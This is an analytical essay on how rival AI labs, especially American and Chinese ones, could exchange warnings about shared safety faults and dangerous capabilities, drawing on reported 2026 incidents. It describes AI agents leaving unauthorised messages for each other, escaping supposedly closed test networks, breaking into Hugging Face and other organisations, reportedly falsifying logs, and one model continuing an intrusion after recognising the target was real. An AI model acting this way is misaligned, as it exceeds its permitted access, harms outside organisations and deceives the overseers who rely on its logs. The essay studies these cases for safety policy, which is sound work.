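The closest working example of a private channel connects only American companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The forum had spent the previous year defining the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers.

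Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines three categories. The last column below compares them with the candidate messages between rival labs.

| Category | What members can share | Closest candidate message |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data | Warning, in part |
| Threats | Information about attempts to access or manipulate models, such as likely attackers and their methods | None |
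| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or model autonomy | Threshold notice |

The forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve someone attacking a model. An agent that edits its own log without an attacker might count as a flaw in "intended functionality" or as a case of model autonomy, but it doesn't clearly fit either.

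The Frontier Model Forum has published little about how companies send messages through it. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, describes a secure and confidential exchange that protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. The update does not explain who at each company receives a message, how quickly they receive it, or whether the forum's staff read it first.

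More is known about what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use what it receives to design better safety tests or to train a model to close a known safety gap. None of the listed uses covers making a model more capable. But the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how, or whether, anyone enforces these limits.

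The forum's February update reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May the forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies and helped the forum develop resources against misuse. It didn't say how many messages members had exchanged or give an example of an accident the exchange had prevented. Because the forum runs the exchange, it also has an incentive to call it a success.

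Outside reporting has documented one use of the forum. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were sharing information through it to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The law on such sharing is uncertain even among American companies. Meserole, the forum's executive director, asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share, particularly about distillation.

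According to an analysis from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, the forum's original aim was safety research and good practice, but it has since become a channel for coordinated efforts against distillation. A Chinese lab that shares this view would probably not accept the forum as a neutral host. The forum plans to try out sharing with other frontier companies, but it hasn't said whether any of them would be Chinese.

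American labs may soon have another channel. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports plans for a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. As such channels multiply, American labs may share more of what they know about one another's failures in places that labs in Hangzhou can't see. So for the same hazard, n is probably higher for a Chinese lab than for a member of the forum.

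### The testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models directly. Each gave the other limited access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software use a model. AI News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* reports that the two companies' models differed sharply in how they handled invented facts and refusals. Both companies also saw models encourage a user's harmful behaviour.

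In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a formal agreement. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the contract would have been legally binding. Each company would have searched the other's commercial models for weaknesses and possible dangers, without access to unreleased models and without keeping the other's data.

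Accounts of what happened next conflict. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* reports that lawyers worked on the contract early in 2026, and that a source did not know whether the companies had concluded it before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. Mint reported that negotiations were still under way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on a summary of the reporting, states that the companies dropped the deal "for unknown reasons".

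Ehsan guesses that revealing where a model breaks hurts a lab commercially right away, while the safety benefit is spread widely. He also guesses that a tester could use the answers for distillation, though this is a weak explanation for a deal limited to models that any customer can already query. His point about liability is stronger. A company that releases a model after a rival has documented a danger leaves a written record that it knew of the risk, so its lawyers may prefer not to receive the document at all. The same could be true of a one-sentence warning, since a recipient that did nothing would have to explain why later.

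Antitrust law may be another obstacle. SBS notes that Amodei has worried that cooperation between leading companies might violate it. In September he called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of AI development, and Altman and Musk expressed sympathy. Paying subscribers then filed an antitrust class action. The suit came months after the lawyers worked on the testing contract, so it probably doesn't explain the outcome, but a lawyer reviewing a message to a competitor today would have it in mind.

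### What outsiders can't see

Outside testers can examine only the models they have access to. Shanghai AI Laboratory excluded anything released after its cut-off date, and even the proposed contract between OpenAI and Anthropic left out unreleased models. A lab may use a model internally for weeks or months before release, giving it access to code and tools that no customer gets. If the model misbehaves during that time, outsiders usually find out only if the lab chooses to tell them, as OpenAI did with the exposed key. Downloading an open-weight model doesn't reveal such incidents either, because its parameters contain no record of what it did on its developer's network.

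Rival labs are especially unlikely to learn about each other's near misses. The forum's May paper recommends leaving near misses out of compulsory incident reports and sharing them through voluntary channels instead, on the grounds that broad reporting rules could bury the serious cases and discourage companies from sharing early signs. That is reasonable within the United States, but the forum's own voluntary channel has no Chinese members, so a lab in Hangzhou would probably never hear about the San Francisco agent.

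Even when a lab publishes, its rival has to wait. Suppose the San Francisco lab will describe the fault in a system card in six weeks, and a similar accident in Hangzhou is equally likely in any week of the coming year. A short private warning then makes a difference only if the accident would happen within those six weeks, or 12% of the year. If the Hangzhou engineers would respond to the system card as they would to the warning, n falls from 0.4 to about 0.05, and the warning is worth about 0.35% of L, compared with 3% if the lab never published.

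## When would a warning about loss-of-control signs prevent harm?

A private warning is worth most in the weeks before the sender publishes the same facts, so the labs have to be quick. People at both labs also have to do their part:

1. Staff at the sending lab notice a loss-of-control sign.
2. They confirm it and work out what it means.
3. They remove sensitive detail and send what is left.
4. Engineers at the rival lab read the message and search their own logs and tests.
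5. They find the same fault or rule it out.
6. If they find it, they change something before it does damage.

Each step can fail in an ordinary way. An agent may delete the record that would have exposed it, or the engineer who sees something odd may mistake it for a bug. Lawyers may block the warning or cut so much that the reader can't tell what to look for. In Hangzhou, the warning may go to a press office that ignores it, the logs may not go back far enough, or a manager may postpone the repair until after a product launch.

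The benefit formula covers only the second half of this list, because it gives the value of a message that the sender has already written. As a made-up example, suppose a lab notices half of its loss-of-control signs, understands half of those in time, and has lawyers who approve half of the resulting warnings. Only one sign in eight would become a message, so a channel could carry few messages even if every one were worth sending.

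### The sign that OpenAI saw in May

In the Hugging Face attack, the process failed at the second step. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet.

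On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The leaders of that response did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate, or why it mattered. After testing resumed, the agents soon set up a new message board, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face.

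OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI said in a talk at a security conference that it learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

People at OpenAI had seen a loss-of-control sign about six weeks before the attack, but they and the people running the security response had not combined what they knew. The company therefore could not have sent a useful warning, even with a communication line to Hangzhou. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

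A public announcement didn't help either. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but OpenAI credits its own alert, which came three days later, and nothing in its account suggests that the announcement led it to check its agents.

The evidence for May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

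### The other incidents of 2026

Other American labs also had cases. Most came from tests run by Irregular, an Israeli company that checks what unreleased models can do. In these, a lab's agent had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The test network should have had no internet connection, but it did, and the agents entered the systems of real organisations.

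| Lab and target | When it happened | When the lab found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 10 July, after signs in May | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI: a separate case in Irregular's tests | May | Late July | Early August |
| Meta: one outside service | May | Late July | 6 August |
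| Google: three companies | May | Late July | 18 September |

The May dates for OpenAI's separate case and for Meta come from Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), which places all the incidents in Irregular's tests in that month. That can't be quite right, since Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of its incidents to April. The late July dates come from Irregular, which confirmed in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* that all four labs had the same issue and that it had told them in late July. Meta's date is the day the company confirmed a report in The Information, according to Fortune (2026).

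VOA also mentions a later report from Australia that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, but gives no dates.

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Staff had not set up the isolation as intended, and he said the company fixed the problem on the day it came to light. Constantin argues that the events are therefore mostly evidence about a supplier that badly configured one test network. They would be alarming evidence about the models if four labs had each lost control of their own model.

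This correction is fair, but it doesn't explain everything the agents did. Anthropic's prompt had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and for much of the time they took the real systems to be part of the exercise. But in all four runs that reached one company, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and carried on. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. A newer research model stopped when it realised it had entered a real system, and Google said its Gemini model stopped in all three of its cases.

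Anthropic's incidents therefore involved two faults. Irregular had left a connection open, and one of Anthropic's models would attack a company after recognising that it was real. A lab in Hangzhou that had never hired Irregular could ignore the open connection, but it would have good reason to ask whether its own agents stop when they recognise that a target is real.

### How one disclosure led to the next

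OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find incidents of its own. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July. Anthropic states that it began a review in response on 23 July, looking for evidence that Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been closed. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The review covered 141,006 test runs. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations.

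The news then reached other labs through the contractor, Irregular. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Irregular credited Anthropic with discovering the problem and that Meta said it had learned of its own case from Irregular. Google also heard in late July. If Irregular's dates are accurate, OpenAI's post led every lab on the list to learn of its own breach within about ten days. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* says instead that Irregular alerted Google after finding that an OpenAI model had entered Hugging Face. The account that begins with Anthropic's search is more likely, because OpenAI describes the test behind the Hugging Face attack as internal.

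A warning that describes what an agent did can uncover a wider range of faults than one that describes the technical cause, and it reveals less about the sender's systems. OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, as OpenAI (2026) explained in an update to its first disclosure, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for the behaviour that OpenAI had described. If it had only checked its own systems for the flaw, it might well have found nothing and stopped looking.

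Irregular knew which clients had used the faulty test network, so it could notify them without any lab having to write to a competitor. No lab could have done this alone. Rival labs that share a supplier already have an intermediary, at least for faults in what the supplier provides.

A lab outside that circle would have learned much less. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. Google made no announcement until a newspaper reported its case. According to Antena 3, it saw no need for one because its model had done no damage. Google's engineers had known about the Gemini case since late July, but an engineer in Hangzhou could not have read about it until 18 September.

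### What the incidents suggest about q and n

The earlier example put n, the chance that a lab would miss a hazard it had, at 0.4, but it looks much higher in Irregular's tests. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest breach, and noticed it only after OpenAI's disclosure. Meta learned of its case from Irregular, and Google seems to have as well. By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations its agents had entered, and neither had detected anything.

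But published cases overrepresent the open connections that labs missed, because a lab that spots one within an hour and closes it has no incident to announce. On 21 July, n also fell for every lab, because a lab in Hangzhou could read OpenAI's post as easily as Anthropic could.

The chance that a rival has the same hazard, q, is harder to estimate. Four labs had the same fault because they had all hired Irregular, and no Chinese lab is among its known affected clients, so the shared fault doesn't show that q is close to 1. The better evidence is that models from all four developers entered real systems in similar conditions. Agents trained separately seem to act alike, which makes it more likely that a Chinese agent would do the same.

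The behaviour was also rare. Anthropic found it in six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If a rival's agents behaved the same way at the same rate, a rival with 5,000 runs would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one case, and one with as many runs as Anthropic would almost certainly find one. Treating every run as independent overstates these chances, because four of Anthropic's six cases came from the same exercise. So q depends partly on how much a lab tests its agents, and a lab that finds nothing may have looked at too few runs.

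The dates also limit what a warning could have achieved. Even if OpenAI had understood its sign at once and written to every frontier lab on 1 June, the warning would have come after Anthropic's earliest breach and Google's breaches. It could have brought Anthropic's search forward by about seven weeks, which would have let the affected company replace its stolen credentials sooner and might have prevented any breaches after 1 June. The warning could most clearly have prevented OpenAI's own attack, but an internal warning would have been enough for that.

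All of this evidence concerns American labs. Anthropic acted on a public post that was likely to embarrass a competitor, and the victim had independently reported the attack it described. A private one-sentence message from a lab in San Francisco to one in Hangzhou would have neither advantage. None of the published accounts describes a Chinese lab searching its records after 21 July, so *a*, the chance that a rival acts on a message, remains untested for Chinese labs, where it matters most.

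### Why the receiver needs little trust

Anthropic did not have to trust OpenAI to act, because everything it needed to check was in its own records. The same applies to any warning that asks a lab to look for a behaviour in its own records. The engineers in Hangzhou can run the search without asking the San Francisco lab for anything, and the result doesn't depend on whether that lab told the truth about its agent. Even if the story was false, they are better off if the search finds a real fault.

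A warning can be useful before the verification systems that Amodei would build first are in place, unlike a promise to slow down, which is useful only once the other side can verify it.

The receiver still has to think the search is worth its cost. Suppose the engineers in Hangzhou see only a 2% chance of finding anything, but a find would save their lab $10 million. They should search if it costs less than $200,000. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's search took about a day, which suggests that a search can be cheap for a lab that keeps good records. So *a* can be reasonably high even when the receiver doubts the sender's motives. But each false alarm would lower the receiver's estimate of the chance of finding something.

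OpenAI's experience is direct evidence that knowing what to look for makes old records more useful. After the attack, OpenAI adjusted its monitoring tools to detect the kinds of behaviour its investigation had uncovered, then used them to review an earlier training run. It found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased as the run went on. OpenAI already had this evidence, but recognised it only after learning what the behaviour looked like. A warning that described the behaviour could help a rival recognise it in its own records without first having an accident.

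A search can also give false reassurance. OpenAI's agents reportedly falsified logs, and engineers who read only such logs would conclude that nothing had happened. The warning from San Francisco therefore has to mention the independent record.

The receiver doesn't need to reply, either. If the sender asked for the results of the search, Hangzhou would have to reveal its own weaknesses to answer, and might suspect that the sender wanted to learn them. Leaving out the request makes the warning easier to accept, but then the sender never learns whether the warning helped. Labs that exchanged warnings this way for years might still be unable to estimate *a* or *r*.

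### A minimal warning, field by field

A warning about a shared fault needs at most five fields. The table shows them filled in for the invented agent in San Francisco. The ratings are rough judgements for this example.

| Field | Sample text | Security cost | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was seen | "An agent used a password nobody had given it, reached an outside server and deleted the record." | Low to moderate | How it found the password and left the network |
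| Setting | "It was testing software by itself in a network that we believed was closed." | Low | Names of the model, its tools and suppliers |
| Severity | "It reached one server, and we know of no damage." | Low, but the legal risk may be high | Who owns the server |
| Containment | "We repaired the fault before sending this." | Low after a repair, high before one | What the repair changed |
| What to check | "Compare your agents' logs with a record that they cannot alter." | Very low | The lab's own search tools |

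The instruction about what to check reveals almost nothing about the sender, because it mostly concerns the receiver's systems. At worst, a careful reader might infer that the sender's logs were once easy to alter. If a lab sent only this instruction, the receiver's engineers would probably put it at the bottom of their long list of other sensible checks, especially since it came from a competitor. Describing what the sender saw gives them a reason to check sooner. The description also reveals what the sender's agent can do, which is the main security risk of sending the message.

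If a warning describes the setting of an incident, engineers at other labs can work out where to look first. In both OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three incidents, the labs were testing hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so a rival would do well to search records of similar tests first. Describing the setting also prevents misreadings. ComplexDiscovery reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. The agents had exceeded their instructions but had not escaped, so a warning that omitted the setting could lead readers to guard against the wrong problem.

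Including severity is harder to justify because it may persuade the receiver to hurry but doesn't change what the receiver should look for. In the earlier example, q was 0.5, n was 0.4 and r was 0.5. If the severity field raised *a* from 0.3 to 0.32, it would add 0.2% of L, or $20 million if L is $10 billion. A lab whose lawyers expected the admission to cost more than that should leave the field out. Reporting a very severe incident also reveals more to a rival. A message that an agent had broken into several well-defended companies would reveal almost as much about the model's abilities as a threshold notice.

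If the labs share a fault, the receiver has to check its own systems whether or not the sender has contained the problem, so containment status matters least in this kind of warning. The simplest rule is to leave out the field for containment status and send the warning only after the repair is finished, unless waiting would put the rival in immediate danger. Until then, an intruder could exploit the fault.

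A warning could also include the sender's name as a sixth field. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the anonymity of reporters among the design choices for incident-reporting systems. An intermediary could remove the name, much as Irregular could tell Meta about the open connection without discussing Anthropic. An anonymous warning is less persuasive, but the name matters less for a warning than for a promise because the receiver can check the warning independently.

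If OpenAI's staff had understood what they saw in late May, they could have written a useful warning in three sentences: "Agents that should work separately have been leaving messages for one another during training. Some have reached the internet from environments that were not supposed to have access. Search your shared systems for text that agents wrote but their tasks did not require." This warning doesn't mention any model or software, and any lab could have acted on it the same day.

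### Warnings about an agent that has reached someone else's systems

Sometimes the danger comes from the sender's own agent, already inside the other country's systems. The agent in the invented example logged in to an outside server. If that server had belonged to a hospital in Hangzhou, the hospital would have needed to know about the login within hours, while the engineers at the Hangzhou lab could have waited a week to hear about their logs.

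The two messages differ in almost every respect:

| | Spillover warning | Shared-fault warning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop damage that the sender's agent is doing | Find a similar fault in the rival's agents |
| Time available | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks |
| Recipient | The affected organisation and its government | Safety engineers at rival labs |
| Essential content | Which system, since when, and whether the agent is still active | What the agent did and what to check |
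| When to send it | Before the repair, if necessary | Usually after the repair |

A spillover warning carries a greater security risk, because the sender has to identify a victim and may have to admit losing control. But silence could be worse if the other government mistakes the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The affected organisation can also check much of the warning without the sender's help, by looking for the intruder in its own systems.

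Even friendly parties can be slow to reach each other. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations on the Monday. By the following Thursday it was still trying to reach one of them. The delay could be longer between the United States and China. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the defence telephone link between the two countries need 48 hours' notice. Calls to the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after two crises, in 1999 and 2001.

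### What the proposed channels would carry

A post by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, previews a design for a dedicated government channel. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

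Under their design, both sides would send messages voluntarily and take on no enforceable commitments. The messages would contain technical facts about shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control, and theft or misuse by non-state groups. The channel would exclude intelligence, wider disputes over AI policy, and arguments about who was responsible. Incidents attributed to a hostile state would be handled elsewhere. Civilian agencies would run the channel and keep it working through regular exchanges outside emergencies. In the US, for instance, the State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier labs.

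Three tiers would govern when and how each side uses the channel. Elmgren and Koh's post does not define each tier, but it bases them on distinctions drawn by the Frontier Model Forum. The forum distinguishes between information sharing (a continuing exchange for learning and prevention), incident reporting (a formal notice to a government body) and incident response. The same division could separate the two kinds of warning. A warning about an agent inside a foreign hospital would require notification and a response, while advice about checking logs would count as information sharing.

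In a later IAPS report, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend supplementing the channel with a standing dialogue that would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Its working groups would include industry representatives, so a warning about a shared fault would be more likely to reach someone who could use it.

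Triolo's suggested trigger, unauthorised access by an agent in either country, is simpler to apply. Applying both tests to the 2026 incidents shows most clearly how they differ.

| Event | An incident under the IAPS definition? | Would Triolo's trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages in training | No | No |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Arguably | Yes |
| Gemini enters three companies and stops | Probably not | Yes, if the companies are in either country |
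| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian health portal | Unclear | No, because Australia is neither country |

Triolo's trigger would produce more messages than the IAPS definition, and officials could apply it without judging how serious an event was. The IAPS definition would keep minor cases out of an emergency channel but would lead to arguments about what counts as "large-scale". Neither would have required a message about what OpenAI's team saw in late May, when a warning about a shared fault would have been most useful. The routine exchanges in the IAPS design could carry such a warning, but only if a lab had first chosen to tell its government.

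The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks for much more than a warning. The think tank wanted the September talks to set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and to define what counts as a genuine security threat. It also called for a working group on slowing frontier development, a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a statement by the two presidents. Only the red phone is close to a warning, and the proposal doesn't specify which concerns would be urgent enough to justify using it.

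One of its smaller suggestions is more useful here: American officials would open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side. This would be a shared-fault warning delivered in person. The security risk would be modest because OpenAI's 37-page report and METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis are already public. The questions could make the briefing more useful than the documents, but answering them could also reveal details that OpenAI deliberately left out.

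The think tank also cites a Reuters report that American officials had floated asking labs in both countries to police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The think tank considers self-policing inadequate after the summer's incidents. That may be right, but information sharing doesn't depend on self-policing, since a lab can send a rival three sentences about a fault whether or not its government regulates it.

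A government channel could also fail because agencies lack the capacity to act on a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that approval from national leaders achieves little unless agencies can evaluate models, coordinate with one another and authorise action. Spillover warnings still have no good alternative to this channel, because only governments can reassure each other about intent. For a shared-fault warning, however, it is enough that one engineer on each side knows how to contact the other.

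## What does notice of a dangerous capability give, and what does it reveal?

Engineers in Hangzhou can act on a warning without believing it, because they can search their own records. They can't check a threshold notice this way, because it describes a model on another lab's computers. If the San Francisco lab writes that its newest model can break into well-defended systems, the Hangzhou lab has to take its word for it, at least until customers can use the model. The notice also reveals how far the sender has progressed.

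### What a notice would mean under current thresholds

OpenAI has already published something very close to a threshold notice. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, the company disclosed that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

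OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and again two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026), when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. A lab that waited for certainty before writing to a rival would have written 25 days later than OpenAI did.

Anthropic sets two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* summarises the lower level, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher level, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 definition previously described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but a model now reaches CB-2 only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout a novel weapon's development. Anthropic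 called this a clarification, although Anthropic (2026) lists it among its policy changes of 26 May as a revision of the threshold. A rival that read "below CB-2" in April and again in June would have been reading about two differently worded thresholds.

Anthropic treats its Claude Opus 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In *Claude Fable 5*, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A yes-or-no notice would leave this out, though a defender would want to know it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, points out that the determination rests mostly on human testers, who judged the model's strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance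 too weak. Two careful labs with the same model could therefore disagree about whether a notice was due.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines could serve the same purpose. A Chinese lab might write that one of its models had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. But the lines would not match OpenAI's level even within one domain, because the laboratory also considers where a model will run and who might misuse it, while OpenAI's level describes only ability.

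### How much time would a notice buy?

A cyber notice is useful mainly to operators of potential targets, such as hospitals, banks and power grids. They can repair known flaws faster and separate their most important systems from the internet. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency sent formal notices to every operator of critical information infrastructure, asking boards and senior managers to reassess their defences, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Engineers at the Hangzhou lab could test their next model for the same ability, protect its weights against theft, and reconsider an open-weight release.

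How long they would have depends on how far Chinese models trail. Geopolitechs collected several estimates in May. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, and the research group Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at roughly seven. Amodei guessed six to twelve months behind Mythos, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, guessed roughly six. These estimates all predate Astra. The gap also grows as tasks get harder. In blind comparisons by users, the best American model led by 27.7 points overall on a chess-style rating scale, but by 46.3 on expert-level tasks. Dangerous capabilities are closer to the expert end, so seven months may underestimate the lag for them.

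Suppose a Chinese lab matches Astra seven months after its release, in early April 2027, and publishes the weights. A hospital that first heard of the ability on Astra's release day would have 212 days to prepare for the published weights. One that heard on 7 August would have 239 days, or 13% more. The extra 27 days matter far more for attacks that use Astra itself, because those could begin on release day, when a hospital without earlier notice would have had no time to prepare.

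OpenAI told the public on 7 August, so a private message to Hangzhou would have added a few hours' warning at most. Private notice gives much extra warning only when the sender would otherwise stay silent until release, or when it uses a model internally and never announces it.

The benefit to the receiving lab is fairly small. The numbers here are again invented. Suppose the chance that its next model has the same ability (q) is 0.5. Labs in both countries already test for cyberattack skills, so the chance that it would miss the ability (n) might be only 0.1. A notice doesn't say what to repair, so let *a* and r both be 0.3. The notice is then worth 0.45% of L, compared with 3% for the short warning. If hardly anyone tested for the ability, n might be 0.5 and the notice would be worth 2.25% of L. Notices are therefore worth most when a model is dangerous in a way that nobody was measuring.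 The benefit to the hospitals and banks would add to these figures, but only if someone passes the notice on to them.

Giving notice can also work against the interests of the sender's government. If Chinese operators repair their systems after an American notice, they close holes that American intelligence agencies might have wanted to use. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to settle this conflict between getting holes fixed and keeping them available for intelligence work.

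### What a single sentence gives away

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, where a general idea creates a risk without detailed specification. He adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible sometimes makes it more likely that someone will manage to copy it. Every threshold notice contains some of this existence information, meaning evidence that a capability is possible.

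Suppose the Hangzhou lab is considering a $200 million project to train an agent that finds software flaws. Success would be worth $400 million, but its managers see only a 30% chance that current methods can do it. The expected return is $120 million, so they don't start. Then a notice arrives from San Francisco. The managers learn nothing from it about the method, but they raise their estimate to 80%. The expected return rises to $320 million, and they approve the project.

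A notice can redirect effort even when everyone already knows the capability is possible. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. An adversary who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and learning which one worries experts shortens the search. This matters more for weapons than for coding. If a government learned that an American model had reached CB-2, it would know which kind of weapons program had just become easier to staff.

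Existence information, the knowledge that a capability is possible, is most valuable to a lab that has the resources to build it but doubts that it would work. For cyber capabilities, this information probably helped rivals little by the time OpenAI published. Every frontier lab already wants agents that write software well, and OpenAI attributed its August finding to advances in coding and cybersecurity together. Forecasts from public test scores had also pointed to that finding. A Chinese lab that is short of chips also can't do much with the knowledge that more chips would work. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top labs had been vocal about how little computing power they have at the frontier.

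A promise to send notices reveals more than the notices do. If the San Francisco lab has promised to notify Hangzhou whenever a model reaches Critical, Hangzhou can infer from each week without a notice that San Francisco has no such model. A lab that wants to keep its slow periods secret can't make that promise, though it could still send notices when it chose.

### Earlier notices and more detailed ones

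OpenAI's posts in August and September show how the risk of giving notice depends on its timing. On 7 August, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal activities that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls and adding encryption and other protection for the model's weights. Foreign spies could infer that the weights were worth stealing and that some protection was still incomplete. A notice at release would carry much less of that risk, but it would repeat what the public already knows by then.

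Sending a notice before training ends disadvantages the sender even more. The rival learns what an unfinished model can do, while the sender may not yet know whether later training will change it. The rival could also use the warning time to reach customers first. Most notices are probably best sent after the sender has secured the weights and before anyone outside the lab can use the model. For Astra, that was some time in August. The reason for waiting is weaker if a model is already dangerous inside the lab, because an accident could spread before release.

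Detail matters as much as timing. The sample texts below are based on what OpenAI published.

| Detail | Sample text | What the receiver can do with it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain only | "A model of ours has reached a dangerous level in cybersecurity." | Tell operators to strengthen defences | That dangerous ability exists in this domain |
| Level | "It meets our Critical threshold." | Compare its own models with a published definition | Roughly how strong the model is |
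| Name of a test | "We measured it partly with ExploitBench." | Run the same test on its own models | Which measure the sender trusts |
| Test score | "It scored 100%." | Estimate how far behind it is | A target to aim for |
| Examples | "It took over a browser and then the computer running it." | Protect the kind of software affected | What combinations of skills are now possible |

A lab that receives the name of a test has nearly everything it needs to check its own model. The score mainly shows how far apart the two labs are. Companies still routinely publish scores because customers want them, and OpenAI disclosed much more than a test's name. It reported that Astra solved every task on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new set of 20 from recent disclosures.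 Astra did much better on them than its predecessor while using far less text, and it exploited two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic likewise names ExploitBench, ExploitGym and other tests on which Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5.

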